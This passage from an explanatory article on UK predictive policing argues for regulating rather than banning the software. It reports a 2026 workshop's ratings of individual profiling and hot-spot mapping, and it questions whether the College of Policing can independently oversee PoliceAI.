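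The best argument for regulating predictive software rather than banning it is that police will always have to decide where to send patrols. Under a ban, commanders would go back to relying on habit and analysts' maps, which use the same records and are harder to check, because a sergeant acting on a hunch leaves no dated forecast to compare with what happened. A ban could also deprive residents of high-crime areas of patrols that, as Pittsburgh's trial suggests, can prevent violence. This argument depends on someone carrying out the checks, and so far most cities that promised them have not done so.

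People with a direct interest may agree more than the campaigns suggest. The 2026 workshop brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics, in mixed groups. All four groups that rated individual risk profiling called it unacceptable. All three that rated hot spot mapping called it a medium risk, suitable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Of the five groups that rated predicting who will become a victim, three chose medium risk and two disagreed. The objections to predicting reoffending were to the idea itself, so a better model would not have answered them. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, and 30 people can't represent the public, but the participants' distinction between profiling individuals and mapping hot spots is close to the one in the AI Act.

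Regulating predictive tools also requires a regulator that can refuse to allow them. Liberty wants PoliceAI to become an independent regulator with enforcement powers. At present the College of Policing hosts it, and the college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset when the force expanded its predictive models. In an interview that Wilding and Burgess quote, Marsh said that the college's job was to test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing". The college would therefore be judging products it is also meant to promote, so Parliament would need to give the power to refuse them to another body.
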